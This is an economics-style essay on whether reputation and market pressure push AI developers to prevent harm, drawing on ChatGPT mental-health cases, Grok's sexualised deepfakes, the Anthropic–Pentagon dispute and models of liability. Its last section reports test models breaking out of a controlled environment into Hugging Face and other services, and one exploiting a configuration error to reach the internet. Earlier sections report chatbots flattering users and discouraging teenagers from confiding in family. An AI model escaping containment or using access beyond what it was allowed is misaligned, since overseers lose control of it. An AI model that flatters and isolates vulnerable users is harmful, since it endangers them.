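A chatbot that agrees with everything may be dangerous to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, even if most people could laugh at the flattery. OpenAI's staff had discussed this risk for years. In 2020 they examined Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to give people AI companions. Many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

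In autumn 2024 OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation. People who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more.

The best-known case began in March 2025, when Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, started writing to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April. That spring, Altman received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and he asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

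Reports of disturbing conversations then spread online. In June OpenAI's head of safety systems told staff what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, a new default model that agreed with users less readily, and Raine's parents filed a wrongful-death suit. OpenAI later added reminders to take breaks, searches for talk of suicide, and alerts to parents. By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The harm in this case preceded the reports. OpenAI was already working on safeguards before the Raine suit, though many reached users after it.

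More deaths and lawsuits followed in 2026. Wan Bowen, a Seattle engineer with epilepsy, died in February. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports her parents' allegation that GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day schedule for coming off her medication. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT about a day after she died and says that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died in April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them.

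In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and in August the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states filed their suits on 14 October. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that they have not proved their allegations in court. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and blames his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

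### Why the threat of losing customers is weak here

Serious harm reaches a small share of users. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that ChatGPT had caused every one of these cases and that all 560,000 people left. If each was worth $800, the company would lose 56 cents per user. A more agreeable personality that raised the value of the average user by a tenth of one per cent would bring in 80 cents. It would pay, however badly those people suffered. (Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.)

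Most of the pressure would therefore have to come from customers who heard about the harm but didn't suffer it. If the news drove away 1% of all users, the loss would be $8 per user, far more than 56 cents. There is little sign that users left in such numbers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update and 800 million by the autumn. It might have grown even faster without the bad news, but the growth must have made losing customers seem unlikely.

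The users most at risk may also find it hardest to cancel. In the joint study, people who tended to form strong attachments, and those who saw the chatbot as a friend, were more likely to suffer negative effects from it. For them, cancelling means losing a companion and whatever it has stored about them. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Some of the users who wanted GPT-4o back may have been among those it put at risk.

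Harm of this kind can also take months to appear. Mathias Habib's family says his conversations with ChatGPT took a dark turn in January, three months before his death. A short product test can't detect harm that develops this slowly. Delay alone makes little difference in the arithmetic above, since a loss of $80 a year from now is still worth $71 today. It matters more that millions of new users sign up in the meantime without knowing of any danger.

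Harm is also hard to discover because the conversations are private. A parent may pay for an account and never see what a child writes there. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Wan's parents allege that it at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors she was reducing her medication. If these claims are true, the product itself lowered p by making it less likely that anyone would notice the harm in time.

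Experts see a similar mismatch across AI risks in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and public authorities the most responsible for addressing the risks. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this misaligns incentives. The ratings are opinions, and most of the risks don't involve chatbots, but the ChatGPT cases fit the pattern.

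Klein and Leffler wrote that where quality is hard to specify in a contract and cheating is very profitable, minimum standards set by government may cost less than relying on reputation. But they added that such standards hurt people who would willingly buy the lower quality. Adults who enjoyed the warmer ChatGPT without coming to harm would have this complaint about a rule against it.

### Trust against engagement

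OpenAI answers that users' long-term trust is worth more than extra use today. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its spokeswoman told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aims for "healthy engagement" and looks at return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. On this view, the A/B test was a poor measure of OpenAI's own interest, and a year-long test might have shown that flattery drives customers away.

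GPT-5 is the best evidence for this argument. OpenAI made it the default although it was less agreeable, and a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI says that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity. If so, the company has little to gain from keeping a distressed teenager online for hours. But the teenagers in danger are the few who may spend whole nights on ChatGPT, which an average of 15 minutes doesn't rule out.

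Events at OpenAI in October 2025 count against the argument. Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be a friend again. Customers could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By the measures OpenAI's managers were using, trust had not yet brought in more business than engagement.

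OpenAI kept some safeguards, and another update that October improved the handling of users in distress. The company seems to have been looking for a level of warmth that would attract more people without harming too many. But the level that earns the most is probably not the best one for users, because the company loses very little when a few of them are harmed.

OpenAI's 2026 measures are weaker evidence of market pressure, because by then the company also had lawsuits to fear. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens two months after Florida sued, in the same month that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children on its social networks. Levy reports that Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar protections. OpenAI responded to the eight states by calling for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". It may only want to avoid a different set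 of court orders in each state. But a company that expected safety to win it customers would have less reason to want its rivals to provide it too.

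## Harms to people who are not customers

An outsider, such as the woman in the fake nude picture, has no subscription to cancel. The developer's self-interest protects her only if the harm costs it business with somebody else. Economists have studied whether this happens at ordinary companies. Much of the evidence comes from Jonathan Karpoff and his co-authors, who measure what misconduct costs the companies that commit it.

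### What a reputation is worth

Karpoff defines a company's reputation as the value of the better terms it gets because the people and firms it deals with trust it. Customers pay more for its products, lenders charge it less interest, suppliers deliver before it has paid, and good employees stay longer. When they trust the company less, they offer worse terms, and the value it loses as a result is its reputational loss. A company can therefore be widely hated without losing any reputation, as long as everyone it deals with keeps offering the same terms.

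Researchers can't observe this loss directly, so they infer it from share prices. Investors who expect worse terms also expect lower profits, and they pay less for the shares. The researchers take the days around the first news of the misconduct and measure how far the price fell beyond what the movement of the whole market would explain. But the price may also fall because investors expect fines and damages. And if the company had faked its accounts, the earlier price was too high, so part of the fall only corrects it. Karpoff's method subtracts both:

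reputational loss = fall in share value − legal penalties − correction of the inflated price

Suppose a company that overstated its profits loses $100 million in value when the truth comes out. If honest accounts would have made it worth $25 million less all along, and its penalties come to $10 million, the reputational loss is the remaining $65 million. Because this figure is calculated by subtraction, it includes any errors in the other two. For example, if investors expected a fine of $30 million and the court imposed only $10 million, the method would count the other $20 million as lost reputation.

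### Fraud and pollution

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to companies that broke environmental law. The companies' market value fell significantly, but by about as much as their legal penalties, and companies with larger penalties lost more. Karpoff and his co-authors concluded that the law disciplines polluters and that reputation does little to deter them.

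The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to the asset manager Mirova's summary, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The first report of an allegation cut the company's share value by an average of 1.69% over two days. In the 148 cases with documented fines, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, but share value fell by only 0.62% on average. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, lost reputation accounted for about 20.5% of the fall, a share they couldn't distinguish from zero. By contrast, Mirova reports that the same researchers' earlier work attributed more than 90% of the penalty for fraud to lost reputation.

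In the study, the size of the fall tracked the eventual fine or damages, but not the type of harm or the cost of cleaning it up. If customers and investors had been punishing the pollution itself, one would expect worse pollution to lead to a larger fall. The study can't rule out a small loss of reputation, which could be hidden in statistical noise.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and again no significant reputational penalty on average. Fines had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so this is not a fully independent check.

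Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found some evidence to the contrary by studying environmental news about all publicly traded US companies from 1980 to 2009. Share prices fell on reports of irresponsible behaviour and rose on reports of responsible behaviour. The falls are compatible with Karpoff's result, because investors also sell when they expect a fine. The rises are harder to explain by fines. Flammer connects them with the view that good environmental conduct gives a company a competitive advantage.

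The method may also miss the effect of a long-standing bad reputation. Brady (2018), in *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, suggests that price falls became smaller because investors were paying more attention and new violations surprised them less. If so, a known polluter's share price may already reflect its reputation before news of a new violation arrives, and a two-day measurement won't detect that effect.

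The threat of losing customers, which Klein and Leffler describe, can deter a company from defrauding its customers but not from pollution that harms only other people. Suppose a chemical plant poisons a river and kills the fish. The fishermen downstream lose their living, but they do no business with the plant, so they can't threaten to stop. The paint makers who buy its chemicals still get the same quality at the same price. If the plant had instead sold them diluted chemicals, they would all worry about the next delivery.

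In the symbols used earlier, the harm to the fishermen counts toward D but not C. Let D = 100 and C = 2, and suppose everyone knows who poisoned the river, so p = 1. The plant still goes ahead for any gain above 2. When the victims are customers, discovery is often the main difficulty, and better information would lead more of them to leave. Better information alone does little for the fishermen, because the people who could punish the plant have no reason of their own to do so.

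### What companies tell their investors

No one has measured reputational losses from AI harms across many companies in this way, but companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) provide an indirect test. US law requires companies registered with the SEC to disclose their material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company therefore has to disclose a harm to outsiders only if the harm also threatens the company's finances.

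Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems caused harm and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that provided or used such systems. They had two language models sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human's judgements. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. In half of these, the company did not disclose the incident's type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing.

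Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers, unreliable behaviour and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power. For example, when Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, the company had already warned of that type of risk in its filings. But its filings contained no matching warning when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80% that same month.

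Allmendinger and colleagues found the same gap within companies, so it does not arise just because some companies disclose more than others and happen to have more system failures. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. The figures for Microsoft were 60% and zero, and for Meta 61% and 4%.

Fraud is a revealing case because it can harm either customers or outsiders. In the AI incidents, the company rarely committed the fraud itself. Usually someone else misused its system, for instance to run scam advertisements with deepfakes on Facebook, and the victims lost money. In 42% of cases, filings contained no warning about this type of risk. This fits Karpoff's explanation that fraud is expensive for a company when it cheats its own counterparties.

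The pattern has changed for some outsiders, though. Before 2024, filings missed 85% of incidents in which discriminatory or toxic content harmed groups of people or society, but since then they have missed 3%. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new European laws, and Allmendinger and colleagues can't separate their effects. For harms to society in the narrower sense, the share missed hardly changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

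The study measured disclosure and did not observe costs. If a filing contains no warning, the harm may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have failed to disclose the cost. A warning doesn't show that reputation was the concern either, because investors care just as much about fines and lawsuits. Disclosure also depends on company size, since an incident that would ruin a small firm may be immaterial to Alphabet. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed the relevant risks even when their systems injured workers or failed their own users. A general sentence about a company's AI could count as a warning, so the true coverage is probably lower than reported.

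The study also provides little information about several of the most important developers because they were not yet filing annual reports. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have filed for years. OpenAI is private, although Allmendinger and colleagues link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement on 1 June and published its registration statement on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The study used filings up to 30 September and needed an annual report from before each incident, so its comparison could not have included SpaceX's or Anthropic's own reports.

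### Grok's pictures of real people

In the Grok case, the victims were easy to identify and the harm was public. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on Elon Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. Around the end of 2025, many asked it to undress the people in the pictures.

The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these images, 81% showed people who presented as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The ages were estimated by an AI model. A picture of someone in a bikini isn't always fake or made without consent, but going by these figures, such pictures seem to have become an ordinary use of the product. The users who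 requested them got what they wanted, while many of the people depicted had never dealt with xAI.

X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's online services regulator, asked X to explain by 9 January how it was protecting people in the UK. That same week, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. X then limited the image tool on its network to paying subscribers, which made the tool harder to abuse but also made it a paid feature.

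On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to have a service blocked in the UK (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The British government also announced that it would outlaw the creation of sexual images without consent. On 14 January X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Storey, *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*).

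The order of events suggests that X acted mainly out of fear of the law. The substantial changes came after official action, and the promise to block images only where they were illegal fits a company responding to legal threats. Fear of losing customers would have given X a reason to stop the images everywhere. The editing restriction did apply everywhere, however, so the law may not be the whole explanation. Public anger rose at the same time as the official pressure, and Apple and Google, whose stores carry the apps, could have pressed for changes in private.

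There seems to be no public measure of what xAI gained or lost from the images. It plausibly gained attention and some subscriptions. The visible burdens were mostly official, such as the investigations and the work of answering them. SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, raised $75 billion from investors in June, so the affair did not cut xAI off from capital. But this is weak evidence about reputation, because the investors were also buying into SpaceX's rocket business.

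The harm continued after X's promises. Reuters found in a test that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit fakes still on the platform. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that by October xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content in the separate Grok app. The restriction again matched the regulator's jurisdiction. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* explains that the regulator had finished gathering evidence but had not yet decided whether X broke the law.

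A developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals might have acted sooner, because it would have had to consider whether those customers wanted their names associated with a tool for undressing women. The harm to the victims would be the same, but C would be larger. A developer's respectable customers can therefore protect outsiders, although this protection depends on what embarrasses those customers.

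### When employees and customers act for outsiders

Karpoff's explanation depends on counterparties responding mainly to what affects their own dealings with a company. But people sometimes refuse to deal with a company because of what it does to others. If enough people do this, C includes harm to outsiders.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Defense Department programme for which Google was helping to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. The people under the drones had no dealings with Google. The company did not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

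The employees raised C, like the engineers in the earlier example who would resign over a harmful release. That may outweigh the profit from a small contract but not from a very large one, so protest works best when the engineers are hard to replace and the company has little to gain.

Google's later record suggests the effect can fade. In 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons. Employees' finances may also matter. An engineer who owns shares she can't sell yet has a reason to avoid a public fight that would lower their price, while one who has already sold can more easily afford to resign. Anthropic's employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching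 $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Boycotts have a mixed record too. In November 2023 Apple, Disney, IBM and others stopped advertising on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. They did this partly to punish the company for an insult to other people and partly to keep their advertisements away from such posts. Musk publicly swore at them in response. A boycott can raise C without changing the conduct if the person in charge is willing to lose the money. This is the opposite of the usual worry that owners care only about money.

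### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and the military was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, but it was willing to keep supplying the military for other work.

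At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would prevent military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued and told the court that the label could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In March, a federal judge in California blocked much of the government's action, but the litigation continued.

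The contract itself mattered little to Anthropic's finances. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to National Law Review, and about $11.6 billion of this came in the second quarter, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, when the dispute took place, so Anthropic was taking in the full value of the contract about every four days. The label was the more serious threat because it could also drive away private companies that worked for the military.

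The refusal also brought Anthropic new customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps, while some users publicly cancelled ChatGPT. Employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, but it had already more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The refusal did not ruin the company, but it is unclear from these figures whether Anthropic would have grown faster or more slowly if it had agreed.

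OpenAI also responded to pressure from customers and staff. Within days, Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added wording that barred the use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. But many of those who protested were Americans who might have been surveilled themselves, so they were not acting purely for outsiders. People in other countries had more reason to fear foreign surveillance, and the new wording did not protect them.

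The tests set out earlier rule out two explanations for Anthropic's refusal. It did not depend on a rival's restraint, because Anthropic kept refusing after OpenAI signed. Nor did it come from fear of legal punishment for agreeing, since the government was punishing the company for refusing. This leaves self-interest and conviction. Anthropic at first stood to lose one contract, but it still refused when the government threatened much of its business, which points towards conviction. However, Anthropic depends on engineers and customers who chose it partly for its caution. If many of them would have left had it agreed, refusing may also have been the profitable choice. Internal estimates from February would help to settle this, but the later growth in revenue would not, because nobody could have been sure of it when the company decided.

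When Anthropic went public in November, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) still mentioned the clash among other controversies. Amodei marked the listing by promising, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company's ownership gives its leaders some freedom to keep that promise. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public purpose, elects four of the seven directors. Other shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust, so they can't force the company to accept a harmful contract or to reject one.

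The founders still need money. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, and that $69.8 billion of this falls due within twelve months. The amount due within twelve months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can make these payments for now. But a customer that supplied a tenth of its revenue could put far more pressure on it than the Defense Department did with its contract.

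## Disasters that would hit the developer too

Some AI disasters would harm the developer too, giving it a reason to prevent them even if the other victims couldn't force it to. Similarly, a chemical plant's owner who drank from the river below the plant would have his own reason to keep it clean, even if the fishermen there had no power over him. If a cyberattack shut down the banks or an epidemic emptied the offices, the developer would lose customers and investors, and perhaps the courts that enforce its contracts. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the economist Mancur Olson (1993) used the example of warlords to work out how much restraint people show when they share in the harm they cause.

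### The bandit who settles down

In the 1920s a warlord named Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his part of China heavily. He also defeated White Wolf, who led a band of roving robbers. Most people in Feng's territory seem to have much preferred him to the robbers, even though he stole every year and they stole and left. A robber who is passing through has no reason to leave anything behind, because if he spares the seed corn, the next gang will take it. A ruler who means to stay collects more over the years if his subjects can count on keeping part of each harvest, since otherwise they won't plant. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and by building roads, as long as these raise the income he can tax.

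Olson calls such a ruler a "stationary bandit" with an encompassing interest in his territory. He takes a lasting share of what it produces, so he loses when it produces less. The size of his share determines how much damage he will tolerate. A ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income will spend another dollar on public goods only if it raises that income by at least three dollars, because otherwise he loses money. He will turn down a road that returns two dollars for each dollar spent, although the country would gain from it. Likewise, he will keep taking more for himself until one more dollar for him costs the country three.

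In general, an actor that bears a share s of the damage will accept up to 1/s dollars of damage for each dollar it gains. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until the damage is at least a hundred times its gain.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a self-interested majority takes less than an autocrat would, because its members also earn incomes in the market. If they earn a large enough share of all market income, the majority redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal level of public goods. Self-interest then achieves everything a good rule could, but only because the group already receives much of society's income.

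The ruler must also expect to stay in power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to reign for 20 years gets 200 by taxing it and 100 by seizing it, so he leaves it alone. If he expects only five more years, taxing it brings only 50, so he does better to seize it. A ruler who doesn't care about the future behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they wished their king a long life.

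Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that the argument treats settled rulers as profit maximisers, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson attributed most of the harm autocrats do to society to their desire for military power, prestige and larger territories. A leader who wants something other than income may damage the source of his income to get it. This also matters for AI companies if their leaders care more about building the most powerful system first than about earning money from it.

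### What a developer stands to lose

A developer bears much of the loss if someone steals its models' weights, or if its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) damage the network on which it trains them. It therefore has an owner's reason to prevent both. Olson began with a remark about this incentive by a villager in southern Italy, who favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and will repair it, as a man repairs bad wiring in his own house.

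OpenAI had annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so OpenAI receives less than one dollar in every 2,000. If a disaster cut its sales by the same proportion as world output, the lost sales alone would not deter OpenAI from causing at least $2,000 of lost output for each dollar it gained.

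Current revenue probably understates OpenAI's stake in the economy, however. In a crisis, customers might cut their spending on AI first. If sales fell by 5% whenever output fell by 1%, the company would accept about $400 of lost output for each dollar it gained, instead of $2,000. Investors have valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue, so they must expect it to earn much more later. It can do so only if the economy still works.

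Developers also need the state, which runs the courts and protects the trade routes that bring them chips. But every other company needs it too, and each can hope that others will preserve it. Olson made this point about large societies. In a population of a million, each person gets about a millionth of the benefit of public order but bears the whole burden of whatever they do to maintain it.

A developer may also focus on the short term. OpenAI loses money and has committed to buy around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, so it depends on what investors think of it next year. A company that might not survive until 2030 gains little from a stable economy in 2040. It gains even less from taking precautions if a rival may cause the same disaster anyway, a problem economists study with models of shared hazard.

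### A company cannot lose more than it owns

Even a developer with a long horizon can only lose what it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this limit can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Someone is judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court orders him to pay. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000. Shavell also considers an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

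Let x be what the company spends on safety, q(x) the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, D the harm to everyone, and V the value of the company. Society does best if the company chooses the x that minimises

x + q(x)D.

A company that is liable for the whole harm, has no insurance and cares only about its expected wealth will instead minimise

x + q(x)V.

If a company is worth less than the harm a disaster would cause, it spends less than it should on preventing it, and if the company is worth little enough, it spends nothing. Shavell was writing about legal damages, but the same limit applies to lost business, because a company can't lose more than it is worth.

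Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and one of its projects has a 4% chance of causing a $20 trillion disaster that would also destroy the company. The developer could cut that chance to 2% by spending $30 billion. That reduction is worth 0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion to the developer. It would lose $10 billion on average by spending the money, so it declines, even though the reduction is worth 0.02 × $20 trillion = $400 billion to society as a whole.

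Because the developer bears a twentieth of the loss in this example, it pays for safety only when each dollar prevents at least $20 of expected harm. Here each dollar would prevent about $13, so the developer doesn't pay for it.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe if the company is liable only for negligence, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing even if the accident happens. If damages are the only threat to the developer and the $30 billion programme counts as proper care, skipping the programme leaves a 4% chance of losing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $40 billion. Running it reduces that expected loss to zero, so the developer pays the $30 billion. But a negligence rule doesn't help if the disaster ruins the developer directly by wiping out its customers, since no court can excuse it from that loss.

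Insurance does not solve the problem either. If the man with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne. For the developer, 95% of the premium would pay for such losses. Shavell (2005) examined a possible remedy: requiring people to hold a minimum of assets or insurance before they may do something dangerous. But no company or insurer could cover a $20 trillion disaster.

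Some of the developer's shareholders have more at stake in a disaster than the company itself. A pension fund might own 1% of the developer and 1% of every other listed company. The safety programme would cost the fund $300 million through its shares in the developer. If half of the $20 trillion would fall on the other companies, the programme would also save the fund about $2 billion in expectation through its shares in them, so the fund should want the developer to pay for it. But OpenAI is not listed, and the pension funds that buy Anthropic's shares can't outvote its founders.

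### Leaders with their own lives at stake

One reply is that the people who make these decisions have more to lose than their shares. In the worst disasters, the chief executive and his children could die too. A pilot takes care partly because he is on the plane. On this view, the limit on what a company can lose doesn't matter much, because no sane person would risk his own life for better quarterly results.

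A leader who believed that a project had a 2% chance of killing him would probably stop it, however profitable it was. But he might underestimate the danger, as pilots sometimes do when they fly into storms. An AI executive has much less experience to go on than a pilot, since nobody has seen a disaster of this kind, and he gains a great deal if the danger turns out to be small. People who think the danger is large may also be less likely to stay in the industry. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, mentions an Anthropic engineer who resigned and who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by the end of the decade above 10%. Many of his colleagues stayed, although they face the same danger.

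Even a leader who judges the odds of a disaster correctly may consider only the risk to himself. Many people accept a chance of about one in 10,000 of dying on the road each year, because driving is useful. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths. A leader could accept that chance without being reckless about his own life, but it would be far too large a risk to impose on everyone else. Many disasters would also stop well short of killing everyone, and a rich executive could expect to live through a banking collapse or a long power cut more comfortably than most people.

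### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

An incident in July 2026 provides a small test of these arguments. AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and of four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that OpenAI was assessing the models' hacking abilities and had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The known damage was far smaller than a $20 trillion disaster, but the models had escaped from OpenAI's own research systems, which the company has every reason to protect.

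OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared. OpenAI said it acted because of the break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also began rewriting that framework.

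Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems during tests. On 31 August the company announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI cut the models off from the internet, sent teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found.

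OpenAI has said that the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The pauses affected research and future models, so customers could keep using the existing ones.

If the two training pauses, 25 days in all, cost OpenAI as much as losing every sale for 25 days, the loss was roughly $3.4 billion, based on sales of $50 billion a year. The true cost may be lower, because sales continued, or higher if rivals used the time to get ahead. A company worth $1.25 trillion would recover $3.4 billion in expected value by cutting its chance of ruin by a little under 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI's managers may quite plausibly have thought the repairs would achieve that, so self-interest alone could explain pauses of this length. By the same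 estimate, a year-long pause would have to cut the chance of ruin by four percentage points. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a year's delay for safety.

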